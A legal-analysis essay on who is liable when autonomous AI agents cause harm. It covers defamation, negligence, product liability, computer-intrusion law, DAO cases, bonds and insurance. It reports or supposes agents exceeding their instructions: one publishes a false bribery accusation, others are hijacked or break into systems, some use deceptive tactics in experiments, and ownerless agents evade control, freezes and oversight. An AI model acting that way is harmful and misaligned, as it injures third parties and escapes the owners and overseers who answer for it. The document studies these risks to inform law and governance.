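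An agent like this still needs other businesses to keep serving it. X, for example, requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, so it can cut off an agent even when the agent's developers can't control it. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread itself across providers and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer but not impossible. That may be true of a level 3 agent, but neither tee_hee_he nor Spore.fun demonstrated it.

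### When the owner dies

An ordinary OpenClaw agent would stop once its dead owner's credit ran out, but an agent with its own wallet could last much longer. If one held $114,072, as the original Spore.fun agent did, and spent $168 a week on its model, the money would last about 13 years without any income. Other costs or a fall in the value of its cryptocurrency would shorten that.

In their speculative *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting call an agent that has lost its owner "feral", like a domestic animal that has returned to the wild. In their account, this happens when the owner dies or loses the keys, or when an online organisation that owned the agent collapses.

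Hu and Fangting say that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die, and that anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money. This is plausible for a simple program stored on a blockchain, which stays there whether or not anyone pays to use it. But Spore.fun's agents ran on rented machines, and if the host erased an agent's memory and sealed keys after the rent went unpaid, a later payment would not bring it back.

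They also expect the agent to drift from the purpose its owner gave it as its memory grows, new models replace old ones, and the market rewards whatever brings in money. Qu and colleagues similarly worry that an agent seeking steady revenue might turn to spam or fraud if these paid better. Both are predictions, and the nearest evidence in either work is the difference between Adam and Eve, which appeared while their developers were still closely involved.

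The fictional 2035 standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

The rule requires a way to report an owner's death to the blockchain, which creates new dangers. A criminal could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent. Someone who already had the dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the profits. The automatic transfer of a valuable agent could also give someone a reason to kill its owner. The fictional designers therefore require several independent witnesses and a waiting period in which the supposedly dead owner can object.

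ERC-7878, a 2025 proposal for Ethereum, lets owners of digital tokens record a will and appoint executors. The tokens pass to the heir after the owner's death is announced and a waiting period ends. For an agent registered under ERC-8004, this might transfer the registry entry, but it would not necessarily give the heir control of a program whose keys are sealed in hardware.

An owner could avoid much of the problem by building the renewal rule suggested for registries into the agent itself, so that the agent stops when the owner fails to renew its permission. Unlike the fictional standard, this rule would not require proof of death. However, an owner who wanted the agent to run forever would leave the rule out.

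Hu and Fangting also ask what would happen if an heir refused the agent. Even if the agent were profitable, the heir could face complaints about things it had done without anyone's instructions.

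## Is the owner or developer liable for an act nobody ordered?

Like the heir, any identifiable owner can face a claim over an act they never ordered, and so can the company that made the model. Suppose a software consultant in California runs an OpenClaw agent with a standing instruction to write a daily blog about open-source projects. One night the agent writes that a named engineer takes bribes to reject other people's code. The accusation is false, and the engineer loses a contract because of it. The consultant never asked for the accusation and was asleep when the agent published it.

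The engineer knows who owns the agent, which company's model wrote the post and which framework ran it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) includes the abstract of a law article that sorts agents into three groups: those built and run by one firm, those built and run by separate but known parties, and those with no identifiable party. The engineer's case belongs to the second group, so each party can blame the others.

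In American law, a false accusation that damages someone's reputation is defamation. The engineer must show that the statement was false, that it was about her, that other people read it and that the defendant was at fault. Carelessness is usually enough if she is a private person, but a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Most of this is easy to show from the blog, but fault is difficult to show because the consultant never saw the sentence before it was published.

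### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. California defines this duty broadly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's Civil Code as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

The consultant didn't choose the words, so the argument would be about his earlier choices. He could have used OpenClaw's approval manager to hold each post until he had read it, or limited the agent to subjects that don't involve named people. A court would weigh the burden of such a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. Reading one blog post a day takes a few minutes, which makes the engineer's case fairly strong. It would be weaker against the owner of an agent that sends hundreds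 of routine messages a day, since reading them all would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put such harm within what a deployer (whoever puts the agent to use) knows or ought to know. It therefore rejects the kind of defence the consultant might offer, that nobody could have expected a blogging agent to invent a bribery scandal. Most of the well-known incidents of 2026 were break-ins, which give an owner little reason to expect defamation. But after the MJ Rathbun case, an owner would find it hard to call an agent's attack on a named engineer unforeseeable. A hobbyist who had never heard of Rathbun would not escape liability on that ground alone, because the test is what a reasonable person in that position would have known.

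The engineer has a stronger case if the consultant reads the post the next morning and leaves it online, because a person has then decided to keep it up. American courts can hold people liable for knowingly leaving a defamatory statement on property they control.

A negligence claim against the model provider is harder. The provider knows that language models invent facts, but it didn't choose the blog's subject or decide that nobody would review the posts. The engineer would have to identify a precaution the provider unreasonably left out, such as a filter for unsupported accusations against real people, and show that it would probably have stopped this post. She could also criticise the framework's maintainers, whose sample program for social media gives the agent standing approval to publish after 30 days. They would answer that the consultant was free to ignore the sample.

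### Product liability in the United States

Product liability concerns the maker's design rather than the owner's conduct. The claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her. In design defect cases, many American courts also require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Product liability has been difficult to apply to software. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) recounts that American courts long treated software as information or a service, and that an appeals court ruled in 1991 that the information in a book is not a product. That has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the mother of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself sued the company whose chatbot he had become attached to. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a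 federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on those grounds, and focused on how the company had designed the chatbot to hold users' attention. This early ruling addressed whether the claims could proceed and did not decide that the product was defective.

The engineer, by contrast, objects to what the post claims, so a court might well see her case as one about information. Product liability also mainly compensates for physical injury and property damage. She would have a better product liability claim if the agent had wiped her hard drive, but defamation is the more natural claim for a damaged reputation.

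Congress could remove part of the difficulty by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The engineer would still have to prove a defect and a kind of harm that the law compensates.

### The EU directive and its open-source exception

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the directive makes producers strictly liable for defects in software and AI systems, including defects that arise as a system keeps learning after release. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If the producer withholds technical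 evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Even so, an engineer in Europe could not use the directive to recover the value of her lost contract. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people don't use purely for work. It does not cover damage to reputation. If the accusation made her clinically depressed, she might claim for that, but she would have to pursue her other losses under national defamation or negligence law.

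A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit that gives away an agent framework, as the OpenClaw Foundation does, would normally be exempt, even if a flaw in the framework's default instruction files caused the harm. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or supplies it in return for personal data that it uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds the free framework into a paid product is liable for defects in the framework too.

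Many owners download the framework themselves, so there is no such company. The victim can then claim only against the model provider, whose paid service counts as a product even though it runs in a data centre. She would have to show that the defect was in the model. The provider could blame the framework's instructions or the owner's, and the directive may not cover the people who wrote those instructions.

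### Treating the agent like an employee

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. The claimant has to prove that the employee committed a wrong while doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, the engineer would not have to show that the consultant was careless.

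Gervais and Nay think the rule transfers well to AI agents. An employer who assigns more tasks is exposed to more claims, and in their view an owner who gives an agent a broad mandate should be too. The agent's instructions would define the scope of its work. The consultant ordered a daily blog and the accusation appeared in it, so it would be hard to argue that the agent acted outside that scope. The answer would be less clear if a stranger had hijacked the agent, as a researcher did with Ash.

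*Who is responsible for agentic AI*, by the law firm Clifford Chance, takes the opposite view and states that vicarious liability "fails by definition" when no human agent was acting. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, supports the premise that computer programs can't be agents in the legal sense, since it classes them as instruments of the people who use them.

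But the consultant could still be liable. If the program is his instrument, then he published the accusation, much as if he had used a printing press. The engineer would still have to prove that he himself was at fault, which she would not need to do if the program were treated as his employee.

### Why Gervais and Nay see no gap

Gervais and Nay give the fullest argument that an agent's autonomy need not leave a gap in responsibility. They start by noting that courts rarely look for a private mental state when deciding what someone intended. Courts hold people to a contract if their words and conduct looked like agreement, whatever they secretly meant. American statutes let programs form binding contracts that no human reviews, because the decision to deploy the program supplies the intent. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees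 did and knew.

An unattended agent is what Gervais and Nay call a phantom. It has real effects, but it isn't a legal person who can answer for them. They think the confusion about such agents comes from mixing up three layers of analysis:

- *Status* concerns whether an AI system can be a legal person with rights and duties.
- *Attribution* concerns whose act something was, and whether the law should treat it as intentional for a particular purpose.
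- *Governance* concerns how society manages the risk and compensates victims, through liability rules, regulation or insurance.

The fact that an agent isn't a person doesn't mean nobody is responsible for what it does. The law makes keepers of dangerous animals pay for the harm the animals do, without having to decide whether the animal meant it. Gervais and Nay think the case for holding people responsible is stronger with AI than with animals, because people choose an agent's design and objectives.

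They also argue that attributing intent to an agent does not amount to making it a legal person. A court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a defamation case but not in a criminal one, whereas personhood would apply across the law. The human or company behind the agent would still pay, and the agent would gain no right to own property or sue. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp, by contrast, would have its own legal personality. Gervais and Nay fear that personhood would help people shift blame away from themselves.

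To decide when an agent's conduct should count as intentional, they propose five factors. The last column applies them to the bribery accusation.

| Factor | What makes attribution more justified | The false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | A wide gap between the instructions and what the system did | Strong: the agent chose its target and its claim |
| Goal persistence | The system adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing an objective | Weak for one post, stronger if the agent reposted it after a deletion |
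| Inducement of reliance | The design predictably wins people's trust | Depends on whether the blog looked like a reliable human source |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why the system acted | Strong if the transcripts don't explain the post |
| Deployment context | High-risk fields such as finance or healthcare, or vulnerable users | Weak: a blog about software is neither |

The factors support different conclusions here, and Gervais and Nay give no weights for combining them. Opacity also fits poorly with the other factors, because courts normally infer intent from conduct they can understand, while this factor makes an agent's conduct easier to treat as intentional when nobody can explain it. Opacity works better as a rule of evidence that stops defendants from benefiting from the obscurity of systems they control.

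Attribution could also be unfair to owners. Intentional wrongs can bring punitive damages and leave fewer defences. If a court treated the accusation as intentional and attributed it to the consultant, he might pay as though he had lied deliberately, when his actual fault was failing to check. Gervais and Nay insist that attribution should vary with its legal purpose. Courts could use this approach to avoid the unfairness, but they would have to apply it case by case.

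### Where foreseeability, fault and proof can fail

Sceptics expect these doctrines to let people escape liability in practice. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depends on blame, the people who design and run agents may cite the agents' autonomy to absolve themselves. It also quotes a concern that owners could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. An owner who never checks an agent's output would then be less exposed to liability than one who reads all of it and misses a mistake.

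Foreseeability depends heavily on how each side describes the harm. The engineer will describe it broadly, as an agent publishing something false about a real person, while the consultant's lawyer will call it an unprompted bribery allegation against someone the consultant had never heard of. Courts usually ask about the general kind of harm, which favours the engineer. The consultant has a better argument if the cause came from outside, such as a model update or a malicious skill. But outsiders' ability to take over agents is a known weakness, as Shapira and colleagues showed, so a careful owner might have been expected to guard against it.

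Intent is harder to establish. If the engineer were a public figure, she would need to prove that the consultant knew the accusation was false or had serious doubts about it. He hadn't read it, so he had no view about it. Gervais and Nay look instead at the decision to deploy the agent. A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and courts may treat someone who deliberately avoids learning of a risk as though he knew of it.

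They support this with two experiments. In one, agents faced a series of failures across fifty trials, and none abandoned its objective. In the other, agents that negotiated with each other used tactics nobody had specified, some of them deceptive. Gervais and Nay argue that as such findings accumulate, owners can less credibly claim to be surprised.

Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiments in controlled settings with little human steering. They offer only modest support for the engineer. Persisting at a set task is different from making false accusations, and Shapira and colleagues' agents, in a more realistic setting, usually asked for instructions. Recklessness also requires that the owner was actually aware of the risk, and an ordinary owner has probably not read the research. The argument is much stronger against a developer that has run such tests itself.

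Proof may be the engineer's most serious obstacle. When she sues, she has none of the agent's transcripts, memory files or model logs. A court can order the consultant to hand over his files, but the agent may have rewritten them since the incident. She may also need an expert to explain the files, and the expert's fee may be more than the lost contract was worth.

Gervais and Nay recommend mandatory logging, and would let courts draw conclusions against defendants who can't reconstruct what their systems did. They also concede that proving specific negligence may be unrealistic for opaque, adaptive systems deployed at scale, even when the harm is foreseeable. For such cases they turn to insurance, compensation funds and forms of liability that don't depend on individual fault. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Existing law can usually connect an agent's act to a known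 owner, as Gervais and Nay claim, but a victim can still lose the case because she can't prove fault.

*Governing AI Agents* suggests starting instead with who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The consultant could have prevented this post most easily, by reading it, while the model provider is best able to pay. A court that applied both criteria might have to divide the damages between them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the complexity and opacity of AI call for "targeted refinements" to existing law, and legislators have mostly made changes on that scale.

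### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Trade unions were among its supporters, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

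The wording covers the consultant as a user and the model provider as a developer. It may also cover the framework's maintainers, since the law has no exception for free software. None of them could use the defense that the agent acted alone.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue, and the engineer must still prove every part of her claim. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and how far someone else was at fault. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified how the bill affected other defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

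The banned argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. The consultant can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but he can apparently argue that he had no reason to expect what it did, using much of the same evidence. Courts will have to decide when a foreseeability defence is only the autonomy defence reworded. The ban should help most against a defendant who has no other defence.

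Other jurisdictions have so far produced guidance. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* describes a Singaporean discussion paper of May 2026, which reached no firm conclusions, and a legal statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, published the statement in July. The statement doesn't bind the courts, which have heard relatively few such cases.

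### Computer intrusion and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Computer-intrusion law would do little to help the engineer, but it is central to the break-ins of 2026. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its prohibitions include intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The consultant's agent didn't break in anywhere, because it posted to a blog it was entitled to use. Even if it had hacked a news site to publish the accusation, the engineer would struggle to sue under the CFAA. Private claimants can recover mainly the costs of damaged or interrupted computer systems, and those losses would be the news site's.

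The CFAA also requires that someone intentionally accessed the computer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered who that person is when an AI agent does the browsing.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's site. According to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*, she relied on the 2016 ruling in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, under which a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have given that third party their passwords.

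The Ninth Circuit, the appeal court for the western United States, overturned the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with help from Perplexity's agent.

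The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* says they worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon may still be able to bring claims based on contract or other wrongs.

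The court limited its ruling to an agent that a user has just told to do something, working through the user's own browser and account. An OpenClaw agent on a rented server connects to other sites from that server, and an automatic heartbeat message may prompt it to do so while its owner is asleep. If the agent is a tool, its owner is the obvious person to treat as having accessed the site. But the owner may not have intended to access that site at all, and then it is unclear whether anyone has committed the offence.

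Model providers might also try to use the ruling. OpenClaw's gateway carries out requests from a rented model much as Comet follows directions from Perplexity's servers. OpenAI would find the argument harder to make about Hugging Face, because it was running its own agents and no outside user was involved to whom a court could attribute the access.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would address the missing intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the CFAA to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The bill calls these people operators, and they would include most owners. Developers would face criminal and civil liability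 if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders.

Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone meant to enter a particular computer. Cases against developers would probably be about what counts as a reasonable safeguard, since large developers test their models' hacking abilities and can hardly deny knowing about them.

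The standard for owners is less clear. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent acts recklessly, although recklessness normally means that a person was aware of a risk and ignored it. A few days earlier, Hawley had instead applied the term to users, writing in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that they would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". An owner who took sensible precautions would have a defence under Hawley's wording, but might still be liable if the test were the agent's own behaviour.

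The bill is about hacking, so it would not help the engineer, and it is far from becoming law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction, and on 9 November the law firm Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the senators would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees interest in AI legislation from both parties but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

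### What a model provider's contract can and can't shift

Legislators are trying to make developers responsible for their agents, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large developer's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

A clause like this can determine whether the provider or the customer bears a loss. If the engineer sued the consultant and won, the consultant might be unable to recover any of the money from the provider. If she sued the provider instead, and the consultant had also agreed in the contract to indemnify it, the provider could recover its loss from him.

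The clause doesn't bind the engineer, because a contract can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. She may not have known the model existed until it accused her of taking bribes. Whether the provider owes her anything depends on the law of defamation, negligence or product liability. For claims it covers, the EU directive explicitly bars producers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person.

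The terms might still affect her case indirectly. If they require customers to review the model's output before publishing it, the provider can cite the consultant's failure to do so as evidence that the fault was his, and AB 316 does not bar that argument. She could answer that the provider sells its model for use in unattended agents and knows that many owners review nothing.

The clause also protects the provider only as far as the customer can pay. If a court held the provider liable to the engineer and the consultant were insolvent, the provider would have a right to reimbursement but would recover almost nothing.

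## Who pays when no owner, or no single owner, can be found?

A judgment against an insolvent consultant may be worth little, but the defamed engineer at least knows whom to sue. Other victims may not, because the agent's owner is anonymous, dead or unable to control it, or because many agents with different owners caused the loss together. Courts do not seem to have decided such a case about an AI agent yet. The nearest precedents concern blockchain projects whose defenders said that software ran everything and no person was in charge.

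### Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members pool money and use digital tokens to vote on decisions. It works through smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain. Anyone can use these programs by sending them a transaction.

The defendant in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, began as a company called bZeroX. Its software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company held administrator keys that allowed it to change the code, suspend trading and control the funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, which ran the same business and collected the fees in its own treasury. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the US, alleged that the founders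 expected the change to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

The statute applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. The CFTC therefore argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that people form by agreement without a charter. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the regulator's theory that token holders join the group when they vote on its decisions. Judge William Orrick accepted that the alleged facts made the DAO an association. He ordered it to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading and from registering with the regulator. The CFTC (2023) said the order also applied to any company that provided the DAO's web hosting or domain name.

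Nobody appeared for the DAO, so Orrick had to treat the CFTC's factual allegations as true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that such a default judgment has limited force as precedent. It also quotes a lawyer who said nobody appeared because anyone who defended the DAO in court would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

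Someone did appear in the next case. Andrew Samuels sued after losing money on about 132 tokens issued by Lido DAO, which pools customers' cryptocurrency and earns fees for helping to run Ethereum. One founder lived in Cyprus, another on a remote Australian territory, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. The court let Samuels's lawyers notify the DAO by unconventional means, and they posted *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido DAO* on its web forum. A proposal on Goverland, a site for DAO votes, warned Lido's token holders that a default judgment might lead outside companies to deny the project service, a concern evidently prompted by the order against Ooki.

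In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a company called Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was only software, which no one owned and anyone could copy. Judge Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument because the complaint alleged that Lido's token holders made decisions by voting, its treasury kept part of the earnings, and it had hired more than 70 people. Samuels was suing the organisation that ran one copy of the software, so it made no difference that others could run their own.

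Chhabria also found that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners even if they never intended to be. General partners are normally jointly and severally liable, which means a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them. The partner who pays can seek contributions from the others.

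This rule gave Samuels defendants who could pay, since he had also sued four investment firms that held Lido's tokens. Chhabria kept three of them in the case because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido or had said they would. He dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged little beyond its purchase of tokens. Chhabria was deciding only whether the claims could proceed. The partnership theory appears not to have reached trial, since the latest item in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, from January 2025, concerns a law firm's bid to help lead the case.

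### The Tornado Cash contracts

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer. Users pay into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides where the money came from. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and in 2022 the US Treasury prohibited dealings with it under a sanctions law.

By then the developers had given up their power over the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter, remove or control those contracts. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The law allowed it to block property in which foreigners had an interest, and the unchangeable contracts were not property. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*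 (2024) explains that nobody could own the contracts because nobody could exclude anyone else from using them.

In *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, BCLP expects the ruling to have limited reach because many DAOs keep some control over their networks. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. But the ruling did not clear the people who built the mixer. American prosecutors had charged two of them, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the other two charges against him.

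### Which reasoning applies to agents

The most useful idea for victims of agents is that a court can still look for the people behind something described as autonomous. Chhabria looked for whoever ran the business and stood to profit. If a few large holders controlled the token votes that shaped new agents on Spore.fun, and hoped to profit from the results, a court could treat them as partners and make them pay for what those agents did. Someone who only bought a few tokens would have a good defence, as Robot Ventures did.

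The partnership theory does not help when a single owner has died or disappeared, because a partnership needs at least two legal persons and an agent is not a legal person. It also does not fit strangers whose agents happen to cause harm together, because the owners have no common business.

The reasoning about Tornado Cash fits most agents poorly. The pools were fixed code, whereas an OpenClaw agent runs on a machine that somebody can switch off and follows files that its owner can edit. An agent sealed in a trusted execution environment with no stop command is more like the pools, but its host can still shut it down. An agent's coins also differ from the pools, which anyone could use, because only the holder of the wallet's key can spend them. The coins therefore look like property, even if it is unclear whose they are when only the agent has the key.

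Together, the cases could encourage developers to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that a DAO which keeps the power to upgrade its contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions. The Lido ruling puts liability on people who help to manage the project. A developer might therefore discard every means of controlling an agent and declare that nobody owns it. Storm's conviction suggests that this might not protect the developer, although the charge was about running a money-transmitting business, not about releasing code. A court could also find that launching an agent nobody can stop is itself careless.

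### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a "canine" framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The framework sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation answers for them. It draws on medieval English law, which treated owned dogs differently from wild foxes and wolves.

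| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

If an AI agent is like a Pomeranian, its owner corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Agents like pit bulls need closer regulation, but a hospital or manufacturer can still be liable for the harm they cause. Society mostly tolerates agents like foxes, which have no owner, though a creator who deliberately released a malicious model, or was extremely careless, could still have to pay.

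The Harvard team recommends regulation to keep high-risk, ownerless agents away from anything dangerous, but it does not propose eliminating them, as medieval England did its wolves. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" stating an agent's owner, identity, permissions, capabilities and authority. Like other credentials, the tags would mainly help a power company or a hospital decide which agents to turn away. For agents that no one can trace to a person, he suggests legal liability like a corporation's, along with industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds or shared liability.

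The framework is clearest about how to prevent harm and less helpful once an agent has caused it, especially if the agent is a fox. MJ Rathbun was low-risk compared with a system that chooses between emergency patients, and its owner stayed anonymous. If society mostly tolerates such agents, people like Shambaugh bear the damage themselves.

An agent can also change category without anyone noticing. A pit bull becomes a wolf when its owner dies, and a fox may become a wolf by installing a new skill. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were closer to escaped pit bulls, though the magazine gives the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI owned the agents and acknowledged them within days, so Hugging Face knew whom to ask for compensation.

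Hu and Fangting draw a bleaker conclusion from wildlife law, under which owners pay for the harm their animals do but nobody pays for the harm done by feral ones. They suggest that the old rule that a hunter owns the wild animal he catches could be the model for a bounty, under which whoever brings an ownerless agent under control would own it. That might work for an agent that holds a lot of money, but one with victims waiting to sue would be much less attractive if its new owner also took on its debts.

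### Should a victim be able to sue the agent?

The need for these remedies depends on why the agent has no effective owner. A company that has lost control of its agent can still pay damages from its other assets. If the owner has died, the estate probably includes the agent's wallet and may owe money to the agent's victims, at least until the executor has distributed everything. The hardest cases are those where the owner is unknown or the agent does harm long after the estate has closed.

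Qu and colleagues discuss giving a self-funding agent limited legal personality, without the rights of a human being. The purpose would be to give courts a lasting entity that can hold assets and obey orders. Victims could sue the agent, courts could fine it or order it to stop, and regulators could require it to carry insurance or post a bond.

The main objection is that owners would hide behind the agent. An owner could register one as a legal person, give it $1,000, set it to work on something risky and withdraw the profits every week. If the agent then caused a $500,000 loss, the victim would have a valid claim against an agent with almost no money. Weinstock's comparison with corporations makes the worry more concrete, because company law protects shareholders from most of a company's debts.

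Qu and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that legal personality should add a defendant without releasing anyone. Victims could claim the agent's own funds, and people who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. The owner in the example would then gain nothing from registering the agent, because the victim could still sue whoever received the Friday payments. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the human owners of an A-corp could also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

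This answer deals better with the shield than with ownerless agents. If nobody can find the owner, the owner's continuing liability produces no money, and legal personality lets victims recover only what the agent itself owns. A-corps could keep some agents from becoming ownerless, since an owner's stake could pass to heirs as company shares do, but they would not help with an agent that never joined the system. Hu and Fangting object more broadly that personhood would legally recognize an agent's independence, when the aim should be to prevent it.

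An ownerless agent would also have no one to speak for it in court. Ooki had people behind it, but they stayed away to protect themselves. A court could probably notify the agent by email, much as Samuels's lawyers notified Lido on a forum, and then enter judgment by default, but the victim would still have to collect the money.

### Taking the agent's money

Suppose the agent behind the $500,000 loss holds $114,072, as the original Spore.fun agent did. If the court could seize all of it, the victim would recover about 23% of the loss.

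A bank would transfer the money if a court ordered it to, but a court cannot move coins in a blockchain wallet without the key. Its best option is to go through a company that handles the agent's assets. Many agents would probably hold stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for dollars, and the main issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address. Exchanges can also refuse to convert the agent's coins. Hu and Fangting compare these measures to quarantine because they isolate the agent without shutting it down.

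An agent can avoid a freeze by holding a currency with no issuer, such as Ether, or by moving its money before the victim gets to court. It could also send the coins through a mixer such as Tornado Cash. The Fifth Circuit has ruled that the Treasury cannot block Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools under existing law. Seizure may also hurt innocent people if the wallet holds customers' deposits. A freeze alone doesn't compensate the victim, but it stops the agent from spending, which may matter more than compensation if the agent is still doing damage.

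### Money set aside in advance

A bond can be collected even if the owner dies or throws away the keys, because the owner deposits the money with someone else before the agent starts work. The amount is hard to set, because a bond large enough to cover the $500,000 loss would stop hobbyists from running agents, while a $10,000 bond would cover only 2% of it.

Insurance can cover a large loss for a modest premium because many owners share the risk. An insurer would also have reason to require a stop command and inspect the agent's records. But insurers have little claims history to set prices with, and a policy normally lapses when nobody pays the premium. A self-funding agent might pay its own premium, if an insurer would deal with it.

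The strongest objection to both, which also applies to registries, is that the owners who comply are mostly the ones a victim could find anyway. Qu and colleagues expect regulation in general to reduce lawful deployments without stopping anonymous ones. A host, platform or payment service would therefore have to refuse agents without cover.

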